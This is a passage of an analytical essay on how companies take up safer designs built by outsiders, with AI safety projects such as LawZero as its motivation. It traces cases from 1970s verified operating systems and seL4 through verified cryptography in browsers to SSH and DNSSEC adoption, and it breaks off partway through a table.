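# When industry adopts safer designs from outsiders: software security, cryptography and machine learning

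## What a demonstration project is meant to achieve

A demonstration project is a working system built mainly to persuade others to build the same way. In computing, universities, nonprofits, volunteers and public programmes have built many of them in the hope of making widely used products safer. These builders are outsiders because they do not control the products they want to change. A university group can write an operating system that withstands attacks, but only the companies behind the popular operating systems can put that design on most people's machines.

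AI safety now has projects of this kind. One is run by LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to build AI that is honest by design, on a budget far below that of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and LawZero's scientific director, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he thought the budget would cover a proof of concept, which could then "convince companies to actually put in the money" for larger systems or for training from scratch. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this was the theory of change, meaning the steps by which a project expects to have its effect.

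Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a similar hope when he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. He wanted to find algorithms for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that worked well in practice and that labs could adopt straight away. If the research succeeded, he was reasonably optimistic about getting labs to use it. He would publish the ideas, talk to people at the labs, advise people pressing the labs to act, and consult on implementation. He thought that even if labs were slow to adopt the algorithms, people who cared about alignment would have something specific to argue for.

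Christiano's optimism was conditional on finding a good algorithm, which suggests that he saw the research as the harder part. Bengio worries more about what comes afterwards. He told Fortune (2026) that he had spoken with leaders across the major labs and that many shared his concerns. But in the 80,000 Hours interview he said that competition leaves companies short of attention, more than of money, for any recipe other than their current one. He also doubted that they understood his idea, since he had not yet put out the mathematics. (LawZero has since published a formal safety case.)

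### Six steps, and what they multiply to

Between a working prototype and a safer world there are at least six things that have to go right.

1. The design works. It does what its builders promise, at least in the laboratory.
2. It works at product scale, with old code, impatient users and people who are trying to break it.
3. Decision-makers notice it. Somebody with authority over the product has to understand it well enough to consider it.
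4. Adoption pays, or somebody requires it.
5. Somebody integrates it, which means fitting it into the product and fixing whatever breaks.
6. It stays on. The company doesn't remove it at the next redesign, or when the first customer complains about speed.

Suppose each step has a 70% chance of success. The number is invented, and for most projects it is probably generous. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

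$$0.7^6 \approx 0.118,$$

or about 12%. Now suppose the builders perfect the design, so that the first step is certain and the other five stay at 70%. The total rises only to about 17%. Outsiders tend to be researchers, and researchers tend to put their effort into the design itself, where on these numbers the most they can gain is five percentage points. Getting every step to 90% would give 53%.

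Treating the steps as independent is a strong assumption. A design that adds no overhead makes several steps easier at once, and in the extreme case where a single fact decides all six, the total is 70%. Success at one step can also make another less likely. A stronger security guarantee may make a design more convincing in the laboratory but too slow to sell, and then the true figure could fall below 12%. The steps also don't always come in order, since a law can pass before any design works at scale. *Nursing innovation*, a review of how new practices enter health care, summarises a 2004 synthesis by Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues in which organisations take up innovations in loops, often without a fixed sequence. The multiplication is therefore useful for seeing how much a theory of change requires, but not as a forecast.

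The US government has long paid for demonstrations in fields such as energy, and by the 1970s Congress wanted to know what they achieved. Glennan, Hederman and colleagues (1978), in *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy*, tried to clarify for its technology office the purpose of such projects and what influences their success. Two years earlier, Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976), in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, had found that large projects with heavy federal funding were particularly prone to difficulty, and that spreading information about the results was not a serious problem. These findings may not carry over completely to software, but if they do, telling people about a design is the easy part, and better publicity will not make many more projects succeed. Publicity also does little for the people Bengio complains about, who have heard of an idea but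 have no time to think about it.

### Levels of adoption

A company may adopt a design by testing it, offering it as an option, making it the default, or requiring it, so that users or developers can no longer go without it. Most disputes about whether a project succeeded are about which of these levels of adoption counts.

Seat belts show how far apart the levels can be. From the early 1960s, buyers could get belts as an option on most American-made cars, yet only 9% of cars had them in 1963, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. Front-seat belts became standard equipment in 1964 in response to state laws, as the National Academies recount. Even among people who had chosen optional belts, only 44% said in a 1960s survey that they wore them all the time. Similarly, a software protection that ships switched off, in a menu few people open, has reached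 the option level but may protect almost nobody.

### Rogers's five attributes

The standard account of why some new things spread comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. *A Research Agenda for Diffusion of Innovations Scholars in the 21st Century* (Singhal and Law, 1997) traces his interest to the drought of 1936, when the ordinary corn on his family's Iowa farm shrivelled while a neighbour's hybrid corn stood tall. This raised the question of why his father had waited to plant the hybrid.

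In Rogers's encyclopedia entry *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations*, five attributes determine how fast an innovation spreads:

- Relative advantage is the degree to which people perceive it as better than what it replaces. Perception matters here more than any objective advantage.
- Compatibility is its fit with the values, past experience and needs of the people who might use it.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption.
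- Trialability is how far people can experiment with it on a limited basis.
- Observability is how visible the results are to others.

A demonstration project mainly affects the last two. *Fitting Health Financing Reforms to Context*, a study of health funding in Uganda, defines trialability in terms of pilots and demonstration projects. A prototype can also correct a false belief about relative advantage, such as the belief that a safe version must be slow, though it will also show if the safe version really is slow.

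Safety designs are at a disadvantage on this list. Rogers (2002) observed in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that preventive innovations spread rather slowly, partly because people must act now to avoid something unwanted later. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. The benefit is also hard to observe because it is the absence of an event, such as a break-in.

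Legal Evolution, a publication on innovation in law, reports Rogers's own figure that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variance in the rate of adoption. That is impressive, but much of it could come from research done after people had adopted the innovation. In *Innovation Adoption Attributes*, Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014) reviewed 71 studies of ease of use, which is closely related to complexity, and found that about 90% had measured it after the adoption decision. People who already use something may well call it easy. These are not necessarily the studies behind Rogers's figure, but the problem is general, and Rogers recognised it. In the talk that Singhal and Law edited, he said that predicting an innovation's spread is much more difficult than studying it afterwards. He also admitted that he had seldom looked at why people resist.

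### Seven candidate conditions

Rogers's attributes fit farmers and households, who decide one by one after talking to their neighbours. Software differs in at least one way, because a handful of companies can decide for a billion people. Tornatzky and Klein listed 30 attributes in 1982, including cost, but Kapoor and colleagues found that later researchers had largely ignored most of those added to Rogers's list. Seven conditions seem worth testing for safer designs from outsiders.

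| Condition | What it means | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Low running cost | The design takes away little speed, memory, accuracy or capability | The adopter loses little if the threat never comes |
| Compatibility | It works with existing code, data, tools and habits without changes to them | Nobody has to rewrite anything first |
| Stand-alone benefit | The first adopter gains even if nobody else adopts | Nobody has to wait for anybody |
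| Gatekeeper | A company or project, such as a browser maker, can switch the design on for all its users | One decision replaces millions |
| Forcing event | An attack, scandal, emergency or law makes the old design costly to keep | Doing nothing stops being free |
| Integrator | A person or team fits the outside design into the product and maintains it | The work has an owner |
| Side benefit | The adopter gets something it wanted for other reasons, such as speed or fewer faulty releases | The safety case needn't carry the decision alone |

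Compatibility has a narrower meaning here than in Rogers, who included values. Several of the conditions already appear in Bengio's reasoning. He expects companies to accept an add-on guardrail, a separate model that checks an AI system's actions, more readily than a new training method. That expectation relies on compatibility. He hopes his method will make models more capable as well as more honest, which would be a side benefit. He also counts on public pressure, regulation and liability to change what companies find profitable.

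These are hypotheses, and there is a reasonable argument against looking for predictors of adoption at all. *Introduction of shared electronic records*, a study of health records at several sites, argued that complex innovations are inherently unpredictable, that looking for reproducible predictors will probably be fruitless, and that the best one can do is explain events as they unfold. That may be right, but people who run a demonstration project expecting companies to copy it are already making a prediction, and it is better for them to write down their assumptions so that a case can contradict them.

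These conditions also have to be applied carefully, because after any success it is easy to find an engineer who championed the design and call that person the integrator, or to pick a scandal from the preceding year and call it the forcing event. A condition counts only if somebody could have recognised it before the outcome was known.

### Remembered successes and borrowed credit

Most histories of outside designs are about the ones that succeeded. Jerker Denrell, a management scholar, has studied how this kind of bias affects beliefs about business. According to an account of his work by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), information about bad strategies becomes scarce because the companies that use them close or change course. A risky practice can then look like a cause of success because the firms it ruined are no longer there to count.

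Suppose that 12 of 100 demonstration projects succeeded, and that 9 of those 12 (75%) had a famous scientist in charge. Anyone who interviewed only the winners would advise the next project to recruit a famous scientist. But if 66 of the 88 failures (75%) had one too, projects led by famous scientists succeeded no more often than the others. Finding this out requires studying the failures as well as the winners.

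Project SAPPHO, a University of Sussex study of industrial innovation, tried to get round the problem. Freeman (1971), in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*, reported that earlier work had almost no studies of failure and a strong "mythologising process" around successes, so the Sussex team matched each success with a failure that used similar technology and aimed at the same market. They completed 29 pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments and took 201 measures on each pair. Only a few measures separated successes from failures. Both kinds of firm ran organised research, formed project teams, took out patents and ran into bugs. Firm size and the scale of the research department made no consistent difference. The successful innovators understood their users much better, did more of their debugging before launch, made better use of outside technology, and put more senior people in charge.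 The seniority result mildly supports the integrator condition, though an integrator without authority may not be much use.

It is also hard to show that a company changed because of the outside design and not for reasons of its own. If a large company ships something similar three years after an outsider publishes a prototype, its engineers may have read the paper, or they may have started earlier and said nothing. The same attack may have prompted both groups to start work. Or the outsider may only have brought the change forward by a year or two. Copied code and dated design documents that name the source are good evidence of influence. A similar design that appeared later is weak evidence, and the outsider's own account is weaker still, since funders reward impact. Even copied code doesn't show whether the company would otherwise have built its own version a little later.

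US government agencies have disagreed on this sort of question. In the 1960s the Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out which research had led to its weapons, going back no more than 20 years. The National Science Foundation responded with the TRACES study, which went back further and gave far more credit to old, undirected science. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and thinks they were meant to discredit the military's result. Whichever study was right, the choice of how far back to look strongly affected which research got the credit.

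The cases in the following sections run from the secure operating systems of the 1970s to the AI projects of 2026. In each, an outsider built a safer design or specified it in full, someone else controlled the products that would use it, and enough dated documents or code survive to follow it through the six steps. Designs that left too few records are excluded, so even the failures here are the better-known ones. As in SAPPHO, each success is paired with a failure as close as possible in threat, period and market. For example, Rust, a programming language, can be compared with CHERI, a processor design, because both prevent the same kind of memory error. When two such designs fare differently, the features they share cannot fully explain why.

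The pairs can show that a condition is unnecessary, if a project succeeded without it, or insufficient, if a project failed despite meeting it. Nobody could use them to estimate how much each condition matters, because they are not a random sample and seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, many more than there are cases.

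## Verified software, 1970s to 2021: operating systems refused, components accepted

By the late 1960s several people could use one large computer at once, and the US armed forces wanted to keep secrets on such machines. The Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to keep records of both kinds of mission on a mainframe that people without security clearance could also use. A Defense Science Board task force had already concluded that the technology of the day couldn't protect classified files on such a system. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces what the government tried next. Lipner took part in much of it, first at MITRE, a nonprofit research centre that advised the Air Force, and later at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

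When the military's "tiger teams" seriously tried to break into existing systems, they always seemed to succeed, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, an Air Force major who took up the problem in 1971, thought patching was hopeless. If a team failed, that might only mean it lacked skill or imagination. He wanted a design that someone could prove was secure.

### The security kernel

Schell's idea was to gather everything that security depends on into a small core, the security kernel. It sits directly above the hardware and checks programs' attempts to access files and devices. Mistakes elsewhere in the operating system can then cause crashes but can't expose secrets. For this to work, the kernel must check every attempt, protect itself from tampering, and stay small enough for people to analyse completely. MITRE's demonstration kernel had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

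Complete analysis meant formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program, or the design for one, matches a precise specification. Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. A proof covers all of them, but it is only as good as the specification, so researchers first had to state exactly what "secure" means. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE produced the standard definition in the mid-1970s. Write $L(x)$ for the level of a program or file, from unclassified up to top secret. In their model a program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if

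$$L(o) \le L(s),$$

and if it reads a file $a$ while writing to a file $b$, then $L(a) \le L(b)$. The second rule is there because of Trojan horses, programs that do their visible job while secretly copying data somewhere else. A general's text editor may contain one, but under this rule it can't copy a secret file into an unclassified one.

Even this definition was open to dispute. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts secure and obeys the rules at every change stays secure. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory argued that the theorem also holds for a system that responds to any request by downgrading every file and program to the lowest security level.

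SRI International, a research institute in California, began the most ambitious of the research systems in 1973. Its Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, was a complete design in 17 layers, with a 400-page formal specification. It relied for protection on capabilities, tokens that each name one object and list what the holder may do with it. *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003) explains that a program could make a capability only by creating one for a new object, with all rights switched on, or by copying an existing one with the same rights or fewer. If the original carries the set of rights $r$ and the program asks for the set $m$, the copy gets $r \cap m$, so no sequence of copies can add a right. The hardware marked each capability in memory with a tag that software couldn't access.

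SRI never finished the proof. Neumann and Feiertag, who worked on the design, write that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system, since the team carried out only some simple illustrative proofs. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) started instead with the lowest-level code of a kernel for running Unix securely. The group verified 35 to 40% of that kernel and thought it could have verified the rest with more resources.

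Speed was also a problem. Ford Aerospace's *KSOS Final Report* (1981) describes a system that the company built as a provably secure replacement for Unix. A 1985 Usenet post, preserved as *Unix (In)Security*, describes what is apparently the same system. According to the post, the kernel fit into 64 kilobytes only after the programmers removed their speed optimisations, and the system's overall performance was about a quarter of ordinary Unix's on the same hardware.

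The security policy also caused problems. A print spooler has to read documents at every level and send each to the right queue, which breaks the rule against writing to a lower level. Designers therefore had to exempt such programs and prove that each one was trustworthy. Information could also leak through channels that the model didn't cover. For example, the system stops an unclassified program from writing to a shared file while a program with top-secret access is reading it. The top-secret program can then signal to the unclassified one, one bit at a time, by reading or not reading the file. Researchers found that they could slow such leaks but not stop them all, and the countermeasures often slowed everyone's work.

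### The Orange Book's promised market

Until the late 1970s, the Department of Defense mostly paid contractors to build secure systems. Steve Walker, an official who had funded several of these projects, then pushed for a different strategy in which the government would publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them, and create demand through its agencies. It published the criteria in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book.

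Each class added requirements to those of the class below it. The counts here are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeated evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also logs who did what, and new files contain no remains of deleted ones | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules against reading up and writing down | 28 |
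| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, made with approved software tools, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The officials behind the Orange Book expected companies to get their existing products through C2 quickly and then add labels to reach B1, which they nicknamed "mandatory access control training wheels". Companies would then move on to the higher classes, which required the real work. Few did, and 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below.

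Agencies asked for highly secure systems in requests for proposals, then waived or weakened the requirement and bought other systems. Evaluation could take years, so secure products tended to be expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market, which kept sales low and the cost per copy high. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach class A1. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* describes it as the first commercially available formally verified operating system, yet Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company gave up formal proof for the next version.

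Commercial buyers cared even less. Banks worried mainly about people altering their records, whereas the upper evaluation classes concentrated on disclosure, and banks had no system of clearances to enforce. The rules also suited some military work badly. Lipner cites a Navy experiment in which a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable for email between security levels. Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes addressed standalone computers, while offices were connecting theirs to networks.

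From 1987 the government settled for a lower level of security. Under the slogan "C2 by '92" it told agencies that handled national-security information to use C2 systems. Most large companies then put their standard products through a C2 evaluation, and an agency could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not been through one. The requirement worked, but C2 was not far above what companies already sold. Lipner leaves open whether they would have added the same features anyway, and he reports that evaluated products later fared no better under attack than others. He thinks the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later National Security Agency (NSA) project, gives the same reason why other attempts to make commercial products more secure failed.

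### DEC's VAX security kernel

DEC was in a stronger position than the research groups because it made the VAX, a very popular minicomputer, and so controlled the product. It also had its own team to turn the security kernel into something customers could run. *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1991) describes a virtual-machine monitor, a layer that makes one computer behave like several isolated ones. Each virtual machine could run DEC's ordinary operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX, with their existing applications. The kernel was fast enough for the team to do much of its development on it.

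DEC was aiming for class A1, which made the work slow. The team kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked lab, off the company's internal network, so that nobody could plant a back door. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but didn't begin full tests at outside sites until late 1989. By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slower and more expensive than DEC's newer models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the common local network, and potential customers complained. Many were also replacing shared computers with workstations.

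DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, who managed the group and made the decision, says the reason was the lack of a market. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales even to close NATO allies, and he didn't think DEC would ever earn back the cost of fixing the gaps. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough customers. Lipner is defending his own decision, but SCOMP's sales support his account. If he is right, compatibility and an integrator together are not enough for adoption when the product needs buyers who will pay extra for safety.

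### seL4 and the helicopter

Nobody had yet proved a complete general-purpose kernel correct down to its code. A group in Sydney did this in 2009 for seL4, a microkernel, which keeps only basic services such as memory management and messages between programs in the privileged core. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein (2009) describes the result as functional correctness, which means that the implementation always follows an abstract specification. If $B$ stands for the set of possible behaviours, then

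$$B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

The kernel will therefore never crash or perform an unsafe operation, as long as the assumptions hold. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, lists these as the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine. The group later proved that the binary matches the C code, which takes the compiler off the list. Their *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* also covers proofs about access control and the flow of information. These proofs go well beyond A1, which required a proof about the design only. Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2 for proof down to the source code, but the final version left it as speculation about the future.

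The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and it performs about as well as other fast kernels of its kind. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 verified lines, 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years of work, including the design and new tools. At that rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, verifying a system of 30 million lines, which is smaller than Linux, would take 100,000 person-years. The rate would probably fall as the system's parts depended more on each other.

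DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a demonstration on real aircraft. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher explains that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could access. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, with critical code running directly on it and non-critical code running on Linux in a virtual machine. The builders could therefore keep old software without having to trust it.

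*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which an autonomous helicopter came under cyber attack over hills in Arizona. The seL4 project reports that a professional team of hackers couldn't compromise it in the air, and that visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention failed to compromise a quadcopter in 2021. By Schell's argument, neither result is strong evidence of security, because the attackers may have lacked time or skill, and the formal proof is better evidence. The more useful finding was that engineers without training in formal methods could retrofit an existing, insecure aircraft.

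Many of seL4's known users resemble the customers of the 1980s. UNSW's *trustworthy systems* page lists a secure communication device used by several defence forces, made by the Australian company Penten, and products in development at the German company HENSOLDT Cyber. The Chinese carmaker NIO has gone further towards the mass market by building seL4 into its vehicle software. No major maker of desktop or phone operating systems has moved its main product to seL4.

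### Three components that browsers adopted

Browser makers, by contrast, have taken in several pieces of academic security work and made them the default for all their users.

HACL\* is a library of cryptographic functions, mainly from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Microsoft Research. Its developers write each function in F\*, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, alongside a short specification based on the published standard. Software then checks that the function matches the specification and never touches memory it shouldn't. It also checks that secret data doesn't influence which instructions run or which addresses they use, because an attacker could otherwise learn the secret from timing. A compiler then turns the function into readable C. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), who introduced the library, found it as fast as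 the best plain C code in the popular libraries OpenSSL and Libsodium, and 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the best hand-tuned assembly code.

In 2017 Mozilla released Firefox 57 with HACL\*'s version of Curve25519, an algorithm that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Benjamin Beurdouche, one of the library's developers, worked with Mozilla's engineers to integrate it. Besides a proof of correctness, Mozilla gained speed. In 2020 Beurdouche and Kevin Jacobs reported on Mozilla's security blog that newer HACL\* code had made the algorithm about 27% faster on 64-bit machines.

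Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, deals with a narrower problem. Curve25519 needs arithmetic modulo the prime $p = 2^{255} - 19$, and such numbers don't fit into a 64-bit register. Programmers therefore split each number into five parts of about 51 bits,

$$x = x_0 + 2^{51}x_1 + 2^{102}x_2 + 2^{153}x_3 + 2^{204}x_4.$$

For the prime $p = 2^{255} - 19$, $2^{255} \equiv 19 \pmod p$, so programmers can multiply the bits above the lowest 255 by 19 and add the result to the lowest 255. If they forget a carry, the answer may be wrong for so few inputs that random tests never find one. They used to repeat this work by hand for each prime and type of processor. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019), in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic*, proved the general method correct once. Their software then fills in a particular prime and word size, simplifies the result into a plain list of operations,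 and proves that no part can overflow.

Fiat-Crypto generated competitively fast code for 80 primes. Google used it to replace hand-written code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind Chrome, and Erbsen, one of Fiat-Crypto's developers, did much of the integration while working at Google. Mozilla adopted Fiat-Crypto's Curve25519 code for 32-bit machines, where Jacobs and Beurdouche measured it at nearly ten times the speed of the old code.

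RLBox takes the opposite approach to proof, because it treats a library as already under an attacker's control. Firefox relies on dozens of outside libraries for fonts, images and sound, and a bug in one of them can let a malicious page take over the process that displays it. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, wanted to confine such libraries without rewriting them. One way to do so is software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues at Berkeley published in 1993. The library gets its own region of memory, with $2^k$ addresses starting at $b$. Before each access, an extra instruction replaces the address $a$ with

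$$a' = b + (a \bmod 2^k).$$

Whatever value an attacker gives to $a$, the result lies inside the region.

This does not protect Firefox from the data that the library returns. If Firefox uses a number from a hijacked library as an array index, a false number can make Firefox read or overwrite its own memory outside the array. RLBox therefore controls the whole exchange between Firefox and the library.

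1. Mozilla compiles the library to WebAssembly, a format that browsers already use to run untrusted code from websites, and from there to machine code. This supplies the fault isolation, though on 64-bit machines there are cheaper ways to get it than the extra instruction.
2. Firefox calls the library only through RLBox, which gives every returned value a "tainted" type. The C++ compiler rejects code that treats a tainted value as an ordinary one, and its error messages give the developer a list of places to fix.
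3. If the value is a pointer, RLBox checks that it leads into the sandbox before Firefox follows it.
4. For other values a developer writes a check, for instance that a number is smaller than the length of the array. RLBox copies the value out of the sandbox first, so that the library can't change it between the check and its use.

In the team's tests, the protection slowed Graphite, a library for complex fonts, by about 85%, and Firefox's font rendering by about 50%. But fonts account for so little of the time a page takes to load that users wouldn't notice. Mozilla first shipped the isolated Graphite in 2020. Two Mozilla engineers, Nathan Froyd and Eric Rahm, co-wrote the paper. With Firefox 95 in December 2021, Mozilla brought RLBox to all its platforms and announced isolation for five libraries.

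### Whether size explains the difference

A plausible explanation is that a company can replace a component much more easily than an operating system. Every implementation of Curve25519 takes in 64 bytes and returns 32, so Mozilla can swap in a new one and restore the old one if the new one causes trouble. Replacing an operating system can break the thousands of programs and drivers that rely on its details.

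Researchers in Project Everest set out to verify all the software behind secure web connections, including the HACL\* cryptographic library and an implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts those connections. Firefox took the cryptographic functions but kept its own TLS code. This is a fairly clean comparison because the research project and the browser were the same in both cases. The larger and messier interface of TLS is a likely reason for the difference, although the verified TLS code may also have been less ready for use. seL4 had modern proof tools and good speed but hasn't displaced the kernels of ordinary computers, which counts against the rival explanation that browsers accepted verified components because proof tools had improved in the decades since PSOS and SCOMP.

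Industry has nevertheless adopted some operating-system designs from outsiders. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which Jochen Liedtke began at a German national research centre. Heiser and Elphinstone report that commercial versions of L4 are used on a large scale and in safety-critical systems. Qualcomm has used one in its modem chips, and Apple uses another in the Secure Enclave, the processor that protects the keys on an iPhone. Intel built MINIX 3, a system that Andrew Tanenbaum's group in Amsterdam designed for reliability, into the management processor of its PC chips. Tanenbaum learned of this from the press in 2017.

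These three cases show that companies do adopt whole operating systems from universities. In each case, the company used the system on processors where customers don't install their own programs, which suggests that adoption depends on how much existing software relies on the old design. However, none of the three companies adopted a verified system, since the L4 versions used were not seL4 and MINIX has never been verified.

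Being easy to swap in doesn't guarantee success. DEC cancelled its VAX kernel even though it could run existing applications. DEC had to sell the kernel to customers who would pay extra for security, whereas Mozilla and Google put verified components into free browsers that people were already using, so users got them without having to choose them.

Lipner may have underrated this route. In 2015 he wrote that commercial customers had never wanted mandatory controls (the label-based rules of class B1 and above), and that systems with them, including Red Hat's version of SELinux, served only some specialised national-security uses. But SELinux, which the NSA developed for Linux, was already on ordinary phones. Google enforced it throughout Android 5.0 in 2014 and wrote the base rules itself, so phone owners had nothing to label or configure. It is hard to tell whether Google's role as gatekeeper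 mattered more than the fact that SELinux was an addition to a kernel Android already used.

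## Internet security protocols from 1995: designs that need many adopters

Mozilla could put verified Curve25519 code into Firefox without asking anyone else, but new protocols are harder to introduce. A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they communicate, so a safer one may not help the first person who installs it.

These protocols differ in how many adopters they need. SSH, from 1995, protects any organisation that installs it. DNSSEC, which signs the internet's address book, works only if both the people who publish an address and the people who look it up use it. S-BGP signs each step of a route across the internet and needs every network on the route to use it.

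### SSH, telnet and FTP

In the early 1990s, people mostly logged in to remote computers with programs such as telnet and rlogin, which sent passwords over the network unencrypted. After an attacker recorded passwords on the network of Helsinki University of Technology, Tatu Ylönen, who worked there, wrote SSH (Secure Shell) and released it in July 1995. When a connection opens, the server proves that it holds its private key, and the two computers then encrypt everything they exchange, including the password. The user's computer remembers the server's public key so that it can detect an impostor on later visits. An attacker who interferes with the first connection can still succeed, but the design doesn't require an outside authority to vouch for keys.

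Ylönen (1995), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, offered SSH free as a complete replacement for rlogin and two related Unix tools. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003), in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, report about 20,000 users by the end of 1995 and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. They argue that SSH avoided the usual difficulty of new protocols because most people had accounts on only a few machines, often just one, so it mattered little to them how many other servers ran SSH. The administrator of those few machines could install the server and tell everyone to switch, and had good reason to, since one stolen password could endanger everybody on a shared computer. SSH also automated the tedious set-up needed to display remote graphical programs on a local screen. It succeeded without help from Microsoft, which went on shipping Windows with a telnet program and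 no SSH program.

Secure file transfer dealt with the same threat in the same years. FTP, the usual way to move files, also sent passwords in readable form, and an organisation could have replaced it without waiting for others. Yet it was still widely used in 2003. Rosasco and Larochelle point out that a stolen FTP password often harmed only its owner, that the secure alternatives came in several incompatible versions, and that none offered a new convenience. A benefit that didn't depend on other adopters therefore wasn't enough when it was small and switching was awkward.

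Later changes to SSH spread mainly through OpenSSH, a free version. Volunteers who develop the OpenBSD operating system released it in 1999, after Ylönen's company had made its licences more restrictive. In *ScanSSH*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) probed over two million random internet addresses each month. They found that the share of SSH servers supporting the improved version 2 of the protocol rose from about 15% in July 2000 to almost 50% in June 2001. Nearly all of the growth was in servers that accepted both versions, so administrators could upgrade without locking out people with old software.

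The same thing may be happening with encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) examined a February 2026 scan of 1.52 million SSH servers and found that 45.2% offered it. About 60% of the 27,012 organisations had no server that offered it, while 23% had it on nearly all of their servers. The researchers call the second group proactive, but OpenSSH made one of these methods its default in 2022, so many organisations probably got it by installing a routine update. Telnet still appears to run on almost 800,000 internet addresses, according to TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026).

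### DNSSEC and the unsigned answer

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Anyone who can forge the answer can send visitors to a different machine. DNSSEC lets the visitor's software check the answer through a chain of signatures that starts with one public key, the key of the DNS root. The root signs the key of .com, .com signs the key of example.com, and example.com signs its own records. Each signed domain also publishes a signed list of the types of record it holds, so an attacker can't pretend that a record doesn't exist.

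Yang, Osterweil and colleagues note in *Deploying Cryptography in Internet-Scale Systems* (2010) that this seemingly simple design took more than a decade and several revisions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body. Neither domain owners nor readers benefit until owners sign and readers check the signatures.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) identifies a further problem for any protocol that proves who sent a message. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email, apparently from Alice. If Alice signs all her email, this one is a forgery, but if she has never adopted signatures, it may be real. Unless Bob can tell which, he must either accept forgeries or reject email from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. SSH reduces the problem by remembering servers. In DNSSEC, a signed .com record shows whether example.com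 uses signatures, so if it does, a missing signature reveals an attack.

### A model of critical mass

Ozment and Schechter describe adoption as a comparison of costs and benefits in which the benefit grows with the number of other adopters. A simplified version of their model shows why some protocols never start. Suppose an adopter gains $s$ alone, plus $b$ for each other adopter, and pays $c$. Someone who adopts after $n$ others gets

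$$s + bn - c,$$

so adoption starts unaided only if $s > c$. Otherwise the adopter needs

$$n = \frac{c-s}{b}$$

earlier adopters to break even.

If $c = 100$, $b = 2$ and $s = 0$, the first adopter loses 100, the eleventh loses 80, and nobody breaks even until 50 others have adopted. If 100 people adopted together, each would gain $2 \times 99 - 100 = 98$, but none has a reason to go first. To get them to adopt one at a time, a sponsor would have to cover the losses of the first 50, which total $100 + 98 + \dots + 2 = 2{,}550$.

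If $s = 120$, the first adopter gains 20 immediately and the second gains 22, so no sponsor is needed. At $s = 90$, only five earlier adopters are needed, so a design that is almost worth adopting alone is much easier to get started than one that is useless alone.

The straight-line benefit is a simplification. Ozment and Schechter use a logarithmic curve, on which early adopters add more benefit than later ones. They also assume that people can see who has adopted and lose nothing by waiting, so everyone has a reason to wait. Their six ways to get past the threshold fit the simple model as follows.

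| Way to start | Ozment and Schechter's example | Effect in the model |
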